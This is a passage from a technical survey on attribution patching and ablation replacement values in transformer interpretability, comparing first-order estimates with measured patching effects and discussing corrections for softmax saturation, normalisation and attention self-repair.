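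In the table above, the estimate captures 78% of the measured effect when the replacement value is the average, 33% when it is zero and 11% when it comes from the contrast prompt. The loss curves as the margin falls, so the estimate gets worse as the replacement value gets further from the original.

For any fixed replacement r, the average squared length of the step is

E‖r − h‖² = E‖h − μ‖² + ‖r − μ‖²

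The average minimises this because it makes the last term zero. Replacing with zero adds ‖μ‖², and using the output from a random other prompt doubles the first term. Suppose a head's average output has length 10 and its outputs typically differ from that average by 1. A typical step then has length 1 for the average, 1.4 for another prompt's output and about 10 for zero. Zero is far outside the range of outputs the head produces, so a gradient measured inside that range may poorly predict how the model responds to it. Zero attention weights, which some methods use as a path endpoint, have a similar problem because the softmax never produces them.

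The average may not be a realistic output either. If a head writes a vector for "Mary" on half the prompts and a vector for "John" on the other half, the average is a mixture that the head never writes. Kramár and colleagues define the effects they measure using outputs from actual reference prompts, which rules out both zero and average replacements.

Resampling, which takes the replacement from a randomly chosen prompt, also uses only real outputs. The first-order formula is linear in r, so averaging the signed estimates over many resampled outputs gives the same result as using μ. The measured effects can still differ. Suppose head 1 contributes 2 on half the prompts and 1 on the rest. On a prompt where it contributes 2, the estimate is 0.0090 for both methods, but the measured loss rises by 0.0116 with μ and by 0.0152 with resampling.

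### Normalisation after the removed output

Removing a head's output can also change how the model scales everything else in the residual stream. In a simplified form of normalisation, the model divides the vector at each position by its length. Suppose the stream contains only head A's output, (3, 0), and head B's output, (0, 4). Their sum is (3, 4), which has length 5, so normalisation turns it into (0.6, 0.8). Let the metric be the first entry of the normalised vector, here 0.6.

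| Head set to zero | Normalised vector afterwards | Measured change | First-order estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 1) | −0.6 | −0.384 |
| B | (1, 0) | +0.4 | +0.384 |

Head B writes nothing to the first entry, but removing it raises the metric because the model then divides A's output by 3 instead of 5. If B writes (0, 4) on every prompt, its score is zero when the replacement value is its average output. When the replacement value is zero, the score reflects only B's effect on the scale. That effect matters to someone deleting B, but it doesn't measure how the model distinguishes between prompts.

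The two estimates cancel exactly because multiplying the whole stream by a constant leaves the normalised vector unchanged. For the same reason, if we count only effects that pass directly through the final normalisation, the zero-based estimates for everything in the stream add up to zero, so they can't be read as shares of the model's final score.

Zeroing a head's output is also a problem when that head supplies nearly all of the stream, because it leaves a tiny vector, which normalisation then scales up to full size. Zhang and Wang's error bound requires smoothness along the whole path, and they note that normalisation layers are smooth only away from inputs with zero variance. Replacing the output with its average usually keeps the stream closer to its normal length.

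### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can damage a model. Deletion removes information the model needs, while spoofing inserts misleading information, either by making the model treat one input as another or by giving it a combination of activations that never occurred in training. They illustrate this with a classifier that relies on one component to tell two inputs apart. Without that component's information, the classifier should give each answer a probability of one half, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. If the component's activation is replaced with its activation on the other input, the classifier assigns probability 1 to the wrong answer and the loss is infinite.

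To reduce spoofing, they replace a component's output with the constant that damages the model least:

a* = the value of a that minimises E[loss of the model with h replaced by a]

The loss here is the KL divergence from the original predictions. No replacement chosen independently of the prompt can have a lower expected loss than the best constant, because a random replacement's expected loss is an average of the losses of individual constants. This applies to zero, average and resampled replacements.

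Li and Janson tested these replacements on the 144 heads and 12 MLP layers of GPT-2 Small, using the name task. For the contrast prompts, they replaced the names with other names chosen at random.

| Replacement | Average rise in loss | Rank correlation with contrast-prompt effects |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 0.590 |
| Average | 0.0405 | 0.825 |
| Resampled | 0.0559 | 0.828 |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 0.907 |
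| Contrast prompt | 0.0296 | 1 |

For the median component, the optimal constant had only 11% of the effect of zero ablation and 33% of the effect of mean ablation. Li and Janson attribute the rest of those effects to spoofing, since the optimal constant gives the model no more information about the prompt than zero or the mean does. But they acknowledge that an optimised constant may activate mechanisms that the model doesn't normally use for the task. The correlations show that optimal ablation and contrast prompts rank components similarly, but not that either ranking is correct.

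Gradients from the intact model don't determine the optimal constant. The first-order estimate is linear in r, so moving r further against the gradient always lowers the predicted loss. With KL divergence as the metric, the estimate is zero for every r, as in K-prune's first layer. Li and Janson instead run gradient descent from the average, which requires many passes through the model for each component and so loses the main advantage of first-order scores.

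The average is a reasonable substitute if the model is close to linear after the head. Li and Janson show that it is the best constant under squared-error loss when the output depends linearly on the component and the slope is unrelated to the component's value. They warn that the average can be an arbitrarily poor choice in a strongly nonlinear model.

### Comparisons of first-order scores

Li and Janson's table concerns measured effects. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark of interpretability methods, tested replacement values in the first-order estimates themselves. They used edge attribution patching to choose circuits of many sizes, then measured how far each circuit's behaviour was from the full model's. They also scored the edges of a model that they had trained to contain a known circuit. Lower is better in the first three columns, and higher is better in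 the last:

| Replacement | GPT-2 Small, names | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, names | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Optimised constant | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Contrast prompt | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |

Contrast prompts did best in the first three columns, which Mueller and colleagues say is unsurprising because the evaluation also replaced everything outside the circuit with values from contrast prompts. In the last column, which compares the scores with the known edges, contrast prompts did slightly worse than the other two replacements. Results from one artificial model aren't conclusive, but these give no sign that contrast prompts are better at finding a circuit in general.

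Zhang and Nanda provide indirect evidence for realistic replacements. They compared two ways of corrupting GPT-2 Small's prompts, rather than zero and average ablation. The first added large random noise to a name's embedding (its initial vector), and the second swapped in the other name. The heads that copy the right name normally gave it 0.58 of their attention. With noise, they split their attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. After a swap, they kept their usual pattern, but with the names' roles exchanged.

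Zhang and Nanda then restored the clean outputs of the heads that steer these copying heads. This recovered the whole logit difference after a swap but only about half of it after noise. Noise also made a head that helps with the task appear to hurt it. They take these results as tentative evidence that unfamiliar inputs break the model's normal mechanisms, and they raise the same concern about ablations.

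The choice of replacement value doesn't always change the conclusion. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* mainly used zero ablation to test whether circuits are specific to one task, and its conclusions held when the experiments were repeated with averages instead of zeros. In contrast, *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, reports that practical versions of mean ablation often barely distinguished between groups of heads in preliminary tests. It therefore relies on zero ablation, but treats a large effect only as evidence that the model depends on the heads under complete removal.

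### Choosing a value for the purpose

Zero is the right replacement for someone who will delete a head and change nothing else, because the rest of the deployed model will then receive zero in place of the head's output. Zero may be unlike what the rest of the model received from that head in training, but the score should include any damage this causes. Training with dropout, which randomly sets activations to zero, could make this difference smaller if it removed whole heads. Li and Janson point out that such training also favors spreading the same computation over many components.

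If the engineer will add the head's average output to the layer's bias, the score should use that average as the replacement value. Otherwise, heads that only supply a constant could score as important. The average must be one vector for all positions, because an ordinary bias can't vary by position. Some pruning methods train the constant that replaces a removed block, which is close to optimal ablation.

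For explaining a behaviour, a contrast prompt is usually the most informative choice, because heads that do the same thing on both prompts score near zero, as in the Colosseum and Louvre example. But it requires a suitable pair of prompts, and Li and Janson note that constructing one takes ingenuity for each new task and may be impossible for broad behaviours. A contrast prompt also shares most of its words with the original, so the replacement value can still carry useful information about the original prompt.

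When no suitable prompt pairs are available, a head's average output over prompts from the task is a practical default replacement for first-order scores. It gives constant heads a score of zero and tends to keep the step short. If a head's outputs fall into distinct groups, as with the "Mary" and "John" vectors, the average lies between the groups, so resampled outputs are better for checking the highest-scoring heads.

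## How closely the estimates match measured effects

Once researchers have chosen a replacement value, they can check the estimates against the effects they measure by patching components one at a time. Published comparisons range from almost perfect agreement to none. Some of that range reflects real differences between models and tasks, and some comes from the different ways researchers measure agreement.

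### What agreement can mean

Suppose patching five heads separately gives effects of 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.1 and 0. The estimates in set A are each a quarter of the measured effect. Those in set B are exact for four of the heads, but the estimate for the head with the largest effect is only 0.05.

| | Estimates A | Estimates B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with measured effects | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Kendall's τ | 1.00 | 0.40 |
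| Patching runs needed to find the two largest effects | 2 | 4 |
| Average error on the two largest effects, as a share of the range | 67.5% | 47.5% |

The correlation shows how close the points lie to a straight line, whatever its slope, so a constant factor of four doesn't affect it. Kendall's τ depends only on the order of the heads. It is the share of pairs that the estimates put in the right order minus the share they put in the wrong order. The third row shows how far down the list of estimates one has to patch to find the heads that matter most. Only the last row measures whether the estimates are the right size, and it is the only row in which B does better than A.

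A is better for shortlisting heads, although every number in it is wrong. The published studies use different rows of this table, so their results can't be compared on a single scale.

### Correlation over edges

Syed and colleagues compared estimated and measured effects for the edges of a small model that completes Python documentation. They found an R² (the square of the correlation) of 0.27, which they called surprisingly weak. The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, which they took to mean that attribution patching overestimates effects by about a factor of two.

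The slope of 0.531 is well below 1 mainly because the points are so scattered, so it doesn't support that reading on its own. The slope of a least-squares line is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two standard deviations. An R² of 0.27 corresponds to a correlation of 0.52, so that ratio is about 0.531/0.52, or 1.02. The estimates and the measured effects therefore varied by almost the same amount.

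The evidence of overestimation is better for a few individual edges. Syed and colleagues took the edge with the most extreme estimate and gradually moved its activation from the clean value to the corrupted one. The logit difference rose steeply at first and then levelled off, so the linear estimate, which extends the starting slope, was too high. The other outlying edges behaved the same way.

A weak correlation over all edges is compatible with good circuit recovery, which only requires a circuit's edges to score higher than the rest.

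### The cost of finding the largest effects

Kramár and colleagues judge estimates by how much compute it takes to find the K components with the largest effects. This includes computing the estimates and then patching components in order of estimated effect. A perfect ranking would need only K patching runs, but ranking a single one of these components far too low can add many more.

Kramár and colleagues report how many patching runs it takes to find 90% of the top components as well as all of them, because a single badly ranked component can greatly increase the number needed to find them all. For example, if nine of the ten most important components are among the top 40 estimates and the tenth is at rank 3,000, finding all ten takes 3,000 runs, while finding nine takes at most 40. The 90% measure showed that their corrected version of attribution patching ranked only a small minority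 of the top components badly.

They tested Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In some experiments the components were the queries, keys, values and outputs of every head at every token position, and in others they were single MLP neurons. One pair of prompts asked for the country of Barcelona or Beijing, and another was a version of the name task. The alternatives to attribution patching all used real patching runs:

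- patching components one by one in random order;
- patching random subsets of components;
- patching fixed blocks of components, then testing the members of the blocks with the largest effects;
- doing the same with blocks nested inside larger blocks.

Attribution patching found the important components with less compute than any of these other methods. It did only somewhat worse when the two prompts were unrelated passages of ordinary text, which Kramár and colleagues take as tentative evidence that it doesn't depend on a carefully matched contrast prompt. It also did well when they averaged over many prompt pairs.

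Many of the worst misses on the city prompts were queries and keys, whose effects pass through the softmax. The results for attention components therefore partly reflect a harder problem than scoring head outputs. Kramár and colleagues also didn't compare the estimated sizes of the effects with the measured sizes, or count false positives.

### Bounding what the ranking missed

The random-subset test of Kramár and colleagues bounds the effect of any component outside the top of the ranking. Let D be the test's estimate of that effect, which is the difference in average effect between subsets with and without the component. If s is the standard error of D, the test statistic for a possible effect of size θ is

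t = (θ − |D|) / s

The null hypothesis in this test is that the component has an effect of at least θ, rather than the usual null hypothesis of no effect. A large t is evidence against an effect of that size. The upper bound is the smallest θ that the test can reject.

Suppose subsets containing a component change the metric by 0.50 on average, subsets without it by 0.46, and the standard error of the difference is 0.01. With many runs, the upper bound on the difference at 99% confidence is 0.04 + 2.33 × 0.01, or about 0.063. Repeating the calculation for every unverified component and taking the largest bound gives a limit for all of them.

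Testing thousands of components at once doesn't require a stricter threshold. The conclusion that every missed effect is below θ is wrong only if some component has an effect of θ or more. To reach that conclusion anyway, the test would have to give the wrong result for that particular component, which happens at most 1% of the time.

Kramár and colleagues applied the test to components outside the top 1,024 of their corrected ranking. In one case, the ranking had missed a fairly large effect, and the bound settled near that effect's true size reasonably early. In another, the ranking had missed no large effect, and the bound kept falling as they added runs. The test also works for an uncorrected ranking, because it uses the estimates only to decide which components to leave out.

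The test assumes that the measured effects are roughly normally distributed and not skewed, and the subset comparison also needs them to be nearly additive. The test bounds the average signed effect, so a component that raises the metric on half the prompts and lowers it on the other half could pass with a bound close to zero.

### Good rankings with poor magnitudes

Zhang and Wang measured the size of the errors directly. For each model and task they took the five components with the largest measured effects, averaged the absolute errors of their estimates, and divided by the range of the measured effects. The tasks were the name task, completing facts, and a "greater-than" task in which the model has to continue a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The uncorrected errors, in percent, were:

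| Model | Names | Greater-than | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 18.1 | 44.1 | – |
| Pythia-410M | 22.3 | 35.7 | 68.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8 | – | 41.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16.5 | 7.4 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8 | 19.5 | 53.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | – | – | 60.8 |

The errors varied more by task than by model. They stayed between 15% and 22% on names and were never below 41% on facts, with no clear trend by model size in either task. However, Zhang and Wang built the contrast prompts by swapping names in the name task and by replacing a word with a random one in the other two, so the table can't separate the effect of the task from the effect of the replacement.

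The lowest error, 7.4%, calls for some caution because it comes from running Gemma on the greater-than task. The task relies on each two-digit number being a single token, but Gemma splits it into two. Zhang and Wang give this as their reason for not running most of the other methods on this task with Gemma. The next lowest error is 14.8%.

These large errors occur in the heads that matter most. On the factual prompts, the median error was 68.7% for Pythia-410M's top five heads, compared with only 4.1% for all its heads. Most heads have little effect on any given prompt, so the median over all heads is a poor guide to the error for the few that an interpretability researcher would study.

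The rankings were much better than the magnitudes:

| Model and task | Error on top five | Kendall's τ, all heads | Top five found on a single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 0.35 | 82% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 0.41 | 78% |
| GPT-2 Small, names | 18.1% | 0.57 | 88% |
| Gemma-2-2B, names | 16.5% | 0.65 | 87% |
| GPT-2 Small, greater-than | 44.1% | 0.69 | 70% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 0.72 | 47% |

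A τ of 0.35 means that the estimates rank about 68% of head pairs in the right order, and a τ of 0.72 means 86%. The setting with the highest τ also has the largest error in the table. Kendall's τ counts a swap between two nearly irrelevant heads as much as a swap between two important ones, so a model with hundreds of irrelevant heads can have a low τ even when the top of its ranking is right, as Pythia-410M does on the name task.

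The last column is an average over separate prompts, whereas Zhang and Wang computed τ after averaging each head's absolute scores over all prompts. On a typical factual prompt, the estimates for Gemma-2-2B included fewer than half of the top five heads by measured effect. After averaging over prompts, they included all five, giving a top-five ranking score of 1. An estimated ranking from a single prompt is therefore much less reliable than one averaged over a few dozen.

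A good overall ranking can still misplace an important head. In GPT-2 Small on the name task, head L4H11 (layer 4, head 11, both counted from zero) has a measured effect of 0.765, the seventh largest of 144. Its estimate is 0.174, too small by a factor of 4.4, which ranks it 27th. A researcher who patched only the 20 heads with the largest estimates would test 19 of the 20 heads with the largest measured effects but miss L4H11.

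This case doesn't quite fit Zhang and Wang's other results for the same model and task, which include a perfect ranking score for the top ten heads. That score should be impossible if the estimates rank the seventh most important head 27th. The two analyses may have used different prompts or averaged the scores differently. The case still shows that a miss this large can occur, but not how often.

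### Whole attention layers in robot models

The most recent comparison uses vision-language-action models, which control robots by turning camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) altered the instructions, for example by swapping "left" and "right" or deleting the text. They then patched activations from the run with the original instruction into the run with the altered one. The metric was the model's training loss, a squared error that depends on the predicted movement.

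The unit of analysis was the whole self-attention output of a layer in the part of the model that generates movements. This output is the sum of the outputs of all the heads in the layer, so the results don't directly show how well the estimates work for single heads.

Estimated and measured effects had a correlation of 0.946 in the model GR00T N1.7, but only 0.089 in the model π0.5, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.49). The π0.5 correlation and p-value together imply about 60 comparisons. If those were independent, the data are compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.3, but not with a strong one.

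Wulff and Cangelosi found that the estimates for π0.5 were usually too small, especially in early layers. When they reversed directions in the instruction, some estimates also had the wrong sign. In four layers the estimates were positive, at most 0.0013, while the measured effects were negative, between −0.05 and −0.35. Leaving out the reversed directions raised the rank correlation from 0.097 to 0.251, which was still not significant at the 5% level.

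The study concludes that attribution patching closely matches both the order and the magnitude of the effects in GR00T N1.7. The correlations support the claim about order, but a high correlation doesn't establish that the magnitudes match, as estimates A showed. The size of the patched component can't by itself explain why attribution patching failed on π0.5, because both experiments patched whole attention outputs. The models differ in too many other ways for this study to identify the cause.

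### When the estimates hold

Taylor's theorem suggests first-order estimates should work best for small changes and for metrics that respond almost linearly. Kramár and colleagues also expect them to work better for small components, such as heads and neurons, than for whole layers. Researchers have tested each of these conditions to some extent, though not always on attention heads.

Component size has the clearest support as an explanation for how large the errors are. Zhang and Wang found median errors of 4% to 7% for head outputs in four models, compared with 42% to 45% for the whole residual stream in two of them and 46% for whole MLP outputs in a third. But small components can also have large errors. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35% for a single neuron's value before its activation function and 4% for its value afterwards. The earlier value still has to pass through that function,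 which is sharply curved.

The evidence that the estimates are more accurate for small changes in activation is less direct. Replacing a head's output with zero usually changes it more than replacing it with the output from another prompt, so zero should give larger errors. It did in four of the five settings where Zhang and Wang tried both. The difference was largest for GPT-2 Small on the name task, where the median error was 13.2% with zero and 4.9% with another prompt's output. The exception was Pythia-410M on the same task, where the median error was 9.4% with zero and 13.3% with another prompt's output. In a separate small test on Pythia-1B, the changes in activation were unusually large and the median error reached 42.6%, about three times as high as in that model's other tests. None of these experiments varied the size of the change while keeping its direction fixed, which Syed and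 colleagues did for a few edges by interpolation.

The length of a change in a head's output also has to be judged relative to the scale of the model's activations. The typical change was more than six times as long in Gemma-2-2B as in GPT-2 Small, but the estimates had similar errors on the name task in both models.

The benefit of near-linear metrics is exact in the two-head example but has hardly been tested on heads in real models. Zhang and Wang compared metrics on the pre-activation values of 128 neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M. The error was 33.3% for the raw logit, 38.9% for the logit difference and 40.9% for the log probability, with overlapping confidence intervals. Much of this error probably comes from the curvature of the neurons' own activation function, which a linear metric can't remove. This suggests that the gain could be larger for head outputs.

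A head's depth predicts the accuracy of its estimate less reliably. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that estimates are poor in the early layers of π0.5 because an early head's output passes through more nonlinear layers. In GPT-2 Small, Zhang and Wang likewise found that curvature changed fastest along the patching path in the first layer and slowest in the last, but they found no such steady trend in Gemma-2-2B. In Pythia-410M, the largest errors on the name task were in layers 11 to 15 of 24, which contain the heads that perform the task.

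## Saturated attention

Kramár and colleagues found that queries and keys were among attribution patching's worst misses. Queries and keys affect the rest of the model through the softmax, which is nearly flat when a token already has almost all of a head's attention, or almost none. The gradient is then close to zero, even if the patch would shift the attention to a different token.

Take one query and change a single key, at position j. Write a_j for that key's score and s_j for its attention weight. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by e^(a_j) gives

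s_j = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a_j − c))),  c = ln Σₖ≠ⱼ e^(a_k)

The changed key doesn't affect c, so the weight is a sigmoid of the score, an S-shaped curve that levels off at 0 and 1 and has slope s_j(1 − s_j). The scores below are relative to c, so a score of 0 gives a weight of one half.

At a score of 6, the weight is 0.9975 and the slope is only 0.0025. If a patch lowers the score to −2, the weight falls by 0.878, but the gradient at 6 predicts a fall of 0.020. Other moves along the same curve give very different errors:

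| Score before and after the patch | Measured change in weight | First-order estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to −2 | −0.878 | −0.020 |
| −2 to 6 | +0.878 | +0.840 |
| 6 to −6 | −0.995 | −0.030 |
| 0 to 8 | +0.500 | +2.000 |

Reversing the patch almost removes the error in the first row, because the curve still has a usable slope at −2. It wouldn't help in the third row, where both ends are flat. In the last row, the estimate overestimates the change because it extends the steepest part of the curve, predicting an impossible weight of 2.5. Verification would catch that overestimate but could easily miss a component with an estimate of −0.020.

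### Tokens that get almost no attention

The low end of the curve is just as flat. If a token has a small weight α and its score rises by Δ, its new weight is

αe^Δ / (1 − α + αe^Δ)

The weight reaches one half when Δ = ln((1 − α)/α), which is about ln(1/α) for small α. A token with a weight of 0.01 needs a rise of 4.6, and one with a weight of 0.001 needs 6.9. Each further tenfold drop in weight adds only about 2.3 to the rise needed, so even a token with a tiny weight can come to receive half the attention. At a weight of 0.001, the gradient estimate is that a rise of 6.9 adds 0.007 to the weight, but the actual increase is 0.499.

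Trained interventions can raise such weights when ordinary patching doesn't. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) studies a method that learns a direction in the model's state and copies only that part of the state from another prompt. In one example, copying the learned direction raised the attention to a site, while copying the whole state left it unchanged. This can happen if different parts of the state have opposite effects on the attention score. Suppose one part raises the score of a token with weight 0.001 by 7 and the rest lowers it by 7. Copying the whole state leaves the weight at 0.001, but copying only the first part raises it to 0.52.

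Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the learned directions had larger effects than whole-state patching at most sites inside the network, mostly through attention. They attribute most of the excess to training objectives that reward large effects, and argue that a larger learned effect is not by itself stronger evidence about the network. A near-zero gradient at one of these sites can be consistent with activation patching even though a trained intervention there has a large effect.

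### From the softmax to a head's score

A saturated softmax directly distorts the scores of the queries and keys that feed into it. It does not distort the scores of the values in the same head this way, because the head's output is linear in its values when the attention weights are fixed. The head's own softmax also doesn't distort the score of the head's output, because the output change comes from two forward runs and so already includes any shift in attention.

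The error also affects the output scores of earlier heads. Suppose an early head writes a vector that a later head uses to form a key. The later head's attention score for a token is 6 with the clean vector and −2 with the contrast vector. The later head adds 3 times that token's attention weight to the logit difference.

| Head | Measured change in logit difference | First-order estimate |
|---|---|---|
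| Early head | −2.63 | −0.06 |
| Later head | −2.63 | −2.63 |

Here the early head affects the logit difference only by influencing where the later head attends, so patching either head has the same effect. Attribution patching estimates the later head's effect exactly but almost completely misses the early head's. The gate gradient can miss it in the same way when the replacement value is zero. In the name task, some heads influence where the copying heads attend, so saturation could hide them even though they belong to the circuit.

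Saturation of the loss makes this worse, because the chain rule multiplies the slopes. In the two-head example, the loss had a slope of −0.018 at a margin of 4. If the early head above acts on a model with that margin, patching it raises the loss by 0.209. The first-order estimate is 0.018 × 3 × 0.020, or about 0.001, which is nearly 200 times too small. Measuring the logit difference instead of the loss removes the small slope of the loss but not that of the attention softmax.

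Layer normalisation can also produce a flat response, especially for a head that dominates the residual stream. Consider a simplified normalisation that divides a vector by its length. If one head writes (10, 0) and everything else writes (0, 1), the normalised vector is (0.995, 0.100). With the first entry as the metric, removing the head lowers the metric by 0.995, but the first-order estimate is a fall of only 0.010. The estimate is small because slightly shrinking a dominant output mostly changes the vector's length, which the normalisation removes, and barely changes its direction.

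### Recomputing the softmax

The correction that Kramár and colleagues propose for queries and keys runs the softmax exactly and linearises only what comes after it. For a query, it has four steps:

1. Save the clean keys, clean attention weights s and the gradient gₖ of the metric with respect to each weight.
2. Save the query from the contrast prompt.
3. Combine the contrast query with the clean keys and apply the softmax, which gives new weights s′.
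4. Score the query by Σₖ (s′ₖ − sₖ)gₖ.

Suppose a head attends to three tokens with weights (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), and the contrast query changes these to (0.02, 0.03, 0.95). If the gradients at the weights are (3, 0, −1), the corrected score is

−0.96 × 3 + 0.02 × 0 + 0.94 × (−1) = −3.82

The ordinary first-order estimate is −0.48 because it uses the gradients at the attention scores, which are close to zero when one token has 98% of the attention. The corrected score equals the exact effect if the metric is linear in the head's output.

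Keys take a little more work because each key affects the attention at its own position and every later one. The method patches each key separately, finds the change in attention for every query that can attend to it, and adds up the resulting scores. For a prompt of T tokens, the obvious procedure recomputes T² weights for each of T keys, so it takes on the order of T³ operations. Kramár and colleagues give a version that takes only on the order of T².

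That saving is possible because changing one key changes only one score for each query. The weights of all the other tokens then rise or fall by the same factor. If the patched key's weight goes from s_j to s′_j, the score for one query is

(s′_j − s_j)(g_j − average gradient of the other tokens)

where the average uses the other tokens' attention weights. One number per pair of query and key is therefore enough.

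Correcting all the queries and keys adds less computation than two forward passes, so attribution patching takes as much computation as fewer than six runs of the model, up from about four.

Kramár and colleagues tested the correction on Pythia-12B with the city prompts, where patching many of the missed queries and keys changed the attention a lot. Recomputing the softmax greatly reduced the number of false negatives and accounted for most of the improvement on these prompts. A separate correction for cancellation removed some of the remaining false negatives.

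The method does nothing about flat slopes further on. With a key scored directly in the example above, the three estimates are:

| Metric | Measured change | Plain estimate | With the softmax recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | −2.63 | −0.06 | −2.63 |
| Loss | +0.209 | +0.001 | +0.047 |

It also doesn't correct the early head's output score, because the saturated softmax is in a later head. Someone scoring edges could recompute the later head's softmax for each edge into a query or key, but GPT-2 Small has 19,008 such edges between heads alone. This would make the gradient method less simple, though it would still avoid rerunning the whole model.

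### Attention self-repair

Gradients at attention scores can vanish even when a head divides its attention evenly, if the tokens it attends to supply similar information. Lowering one token's score moves its attention to the others, and the head's output hardly changes. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) call this attention self-repair in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*.

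The derivation uses two softmax derivatives. Raising a_j raises its own weight at the rate s_j(1 − s_j) and lowers every other weight sₖ at the rate sₖs_j. Let z be an output logit and gₖ its gradient with respect to sₖ. The chain rule gives

∂z/∂a_j = g_j s_j(1 − s_j) − Σₖ≠ⱼ gₖ sₖ s_j

The weights sum to 1, so 1 − s_j is the sum of all the other weights. Substituting this gives

∂z/∂a_j = s_j Σₖ≠ⱼ sₖ(g_j − gₖ)

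In this formula, the gradient can be small for three reasons. The token may have little attention, so s_j is small, or nearly all of it, so every other s_k is small. These two cases are the flat ends of the sigmoid. The third case is self-repair, where the tokens that share the attention may have the same effect on the output, so g_j − g_k is small.

Edin and colleagues illustrate it with attention weights [0.5, 0.5, 0] and values [1, 1, 0]. If z is the head's output, the gradients at the weights are also [1, 1, 0], and

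∂z/∂a₁ = 0.5 × [0.5 × (1 − 1) + 0 × (1 − 0)] = 0

The gradient at a₂ is zero for the same reason. Removing either score alone moves its attention to the other token and leaves the output at 1. Removing both moves all the attention to the third token, and the output falls to 0.

Softmax weights are never exactly zero, but the gradient can still be very small. With weights of 0.499, 0.499 and 0.002, the gradient at a₁ is about 0.001, while removing the first two tokens together lowers the output by 0.998. Edin and colleagues prove that if all the tokens with weights above ε have the same gradient g, the gradient at the score of any of them is at most ε times that token's weight times the sum of the differences between g and the remaining tokens' gradients.

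Recomputing the softmax after changing one of these scores correctly shows almost no effect, because attention shifts to the other token. Patching the query, however, can change both scores at once. If the new query lowers both scores by 8 relative to the third token's, the output falls by 0.855, but the plain gradient predicts a fall of 0.016. Kramár and colleagues' correction captures this change because it recomputes all the weights together.

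To look for self-repair in trained models, Edin and colleagues searched for attention patterns that met three conditions: at least one weight was in the top 1% by weight times gradient, at least two weights were above 0.01, and the gradients at those weights differed little. Every input had such patterns, and the average number per input ranged from 65 to 1,200 depending on the model and dataset. When they removed the two largest scores in each pattern together, the effect was consistently larger than the sum of the effects of removing each score alone.

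That result supports the mechanism, because the search selected patterns where the formula predicts a gap. The result doesn't show how much of the error in a typical head's score comes from self-repair. The counts also depend on the thresholds, which the researchers say they used only to get cases to plot.

### Three changes to the backward pass

Edin and colleagues propose a correction called Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM). It leaves the forward passes unchanged and makes three changes during backpropagation.

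The first recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature by dividing the scores by 2, which evens out the weights. In the three-token example, the weights change from 0.499, 0.499 and 0.002 to 0.485, 0.485 and 0.031. The gradient formula then gives 0.015 instead of 0.001, because the third token, whose gradient differs from the other two, now has more weight. The same change helps with ordinary saturation. At a score of 6, it raises the sigmoid's slope from 0.0025 to 0.045.

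Edin and colleagues chose a temperature of 2 from results on one model and two datasets, and had no derivation for it. They later found that the best temperature differed between models and datasets, and that very high temperatures made the results worse.

The second change treats the scale in layer normalisation as a constant. For the dominant head above, this raises the estimated fall from 0.010 to 0.995, which is exactly right. But it can also miss a real effect. In the earlier example with head outputs (3, 0) and (0, 4), it gives the correct change of −0.6 for head A but zero for head B, whose removal raises the metric by 0.4 through the rescaling. Freezing the scale therefore measures a head's direct contribution and leaves out its effect on everything else in the stream.

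The third change halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. GIM does this for queries times keys, attention weights times values, and the gated products in some MLP layers. Edin and colleagues explain it with an input X = 3, a query of 4X and a key of 5X. Their product is 12 × 15 = 180, so setting X to zero lowers the product by 180. The gradient estimate is

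3 × (4 × 15 + 12 × 5) = 360

The original estimate counts the full product twice, once through the query and once through the key. Halving it fixes this case exactly. But if a head affects only the query and the key stays at 15, the original estimate of 180 is correct, and halving it introduces an error. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that dividing by 2 is too coarse for single components, which may contribute much more to one side of a product than to the other.

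They measured what each change adds on a related but cheaper task, scoring the importance of input tokens. Comprehensiveness is the change in the model's output after removing the highest-scoring tokens, so a higher value is better. Sufficiency is the change after removing the lowest-scoring ones, so a lower value is better. Averaged over the 30 combinations of five models and six datasets, their results are:

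| Version | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| All three changes | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Without the higher temperature | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Without the frozen normalisation | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Without the halving | 0.36 | 0.60 |

Edin and colleagues conclude that all three changes contribute, but most of the gain comes from the two that don't involve the temperature. Attention self-repair may be common, but correcting for it may not be the main reason GIM works. These results are for token scores, and each change's share of the gain could be different for heads or edges.

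### Good circuits and poor estimates for single heads

To find circuits, GIM uses edge attribution patching with the modified backward pass. Edin and colleagues tested it on Mueller and colleagues' benchmark. The benchmark's CPR score is the area under the curve of recovered performance against circuit size, and its CMD score is the average distance from the full model's performance.

| Method | Average CPR (higher is better) | Average CMD (lower is better) |
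|---|---|---|
| Plain edge attribution patching | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| Integrated gradients on inputs | 1.56 | 0.07 |
| GIM | 2.13 | 0.07 |

GIM had the best CPR in ten of the eleven settings. In the other, the name task in GPT-2 Small, exact edge patching scored slightly higher (2.30 against 2.24). Random scores average 0.27. GIM takes about as long to run as plain edge attribution patching, whereas integrated gradients repeats the backward pass along a path.

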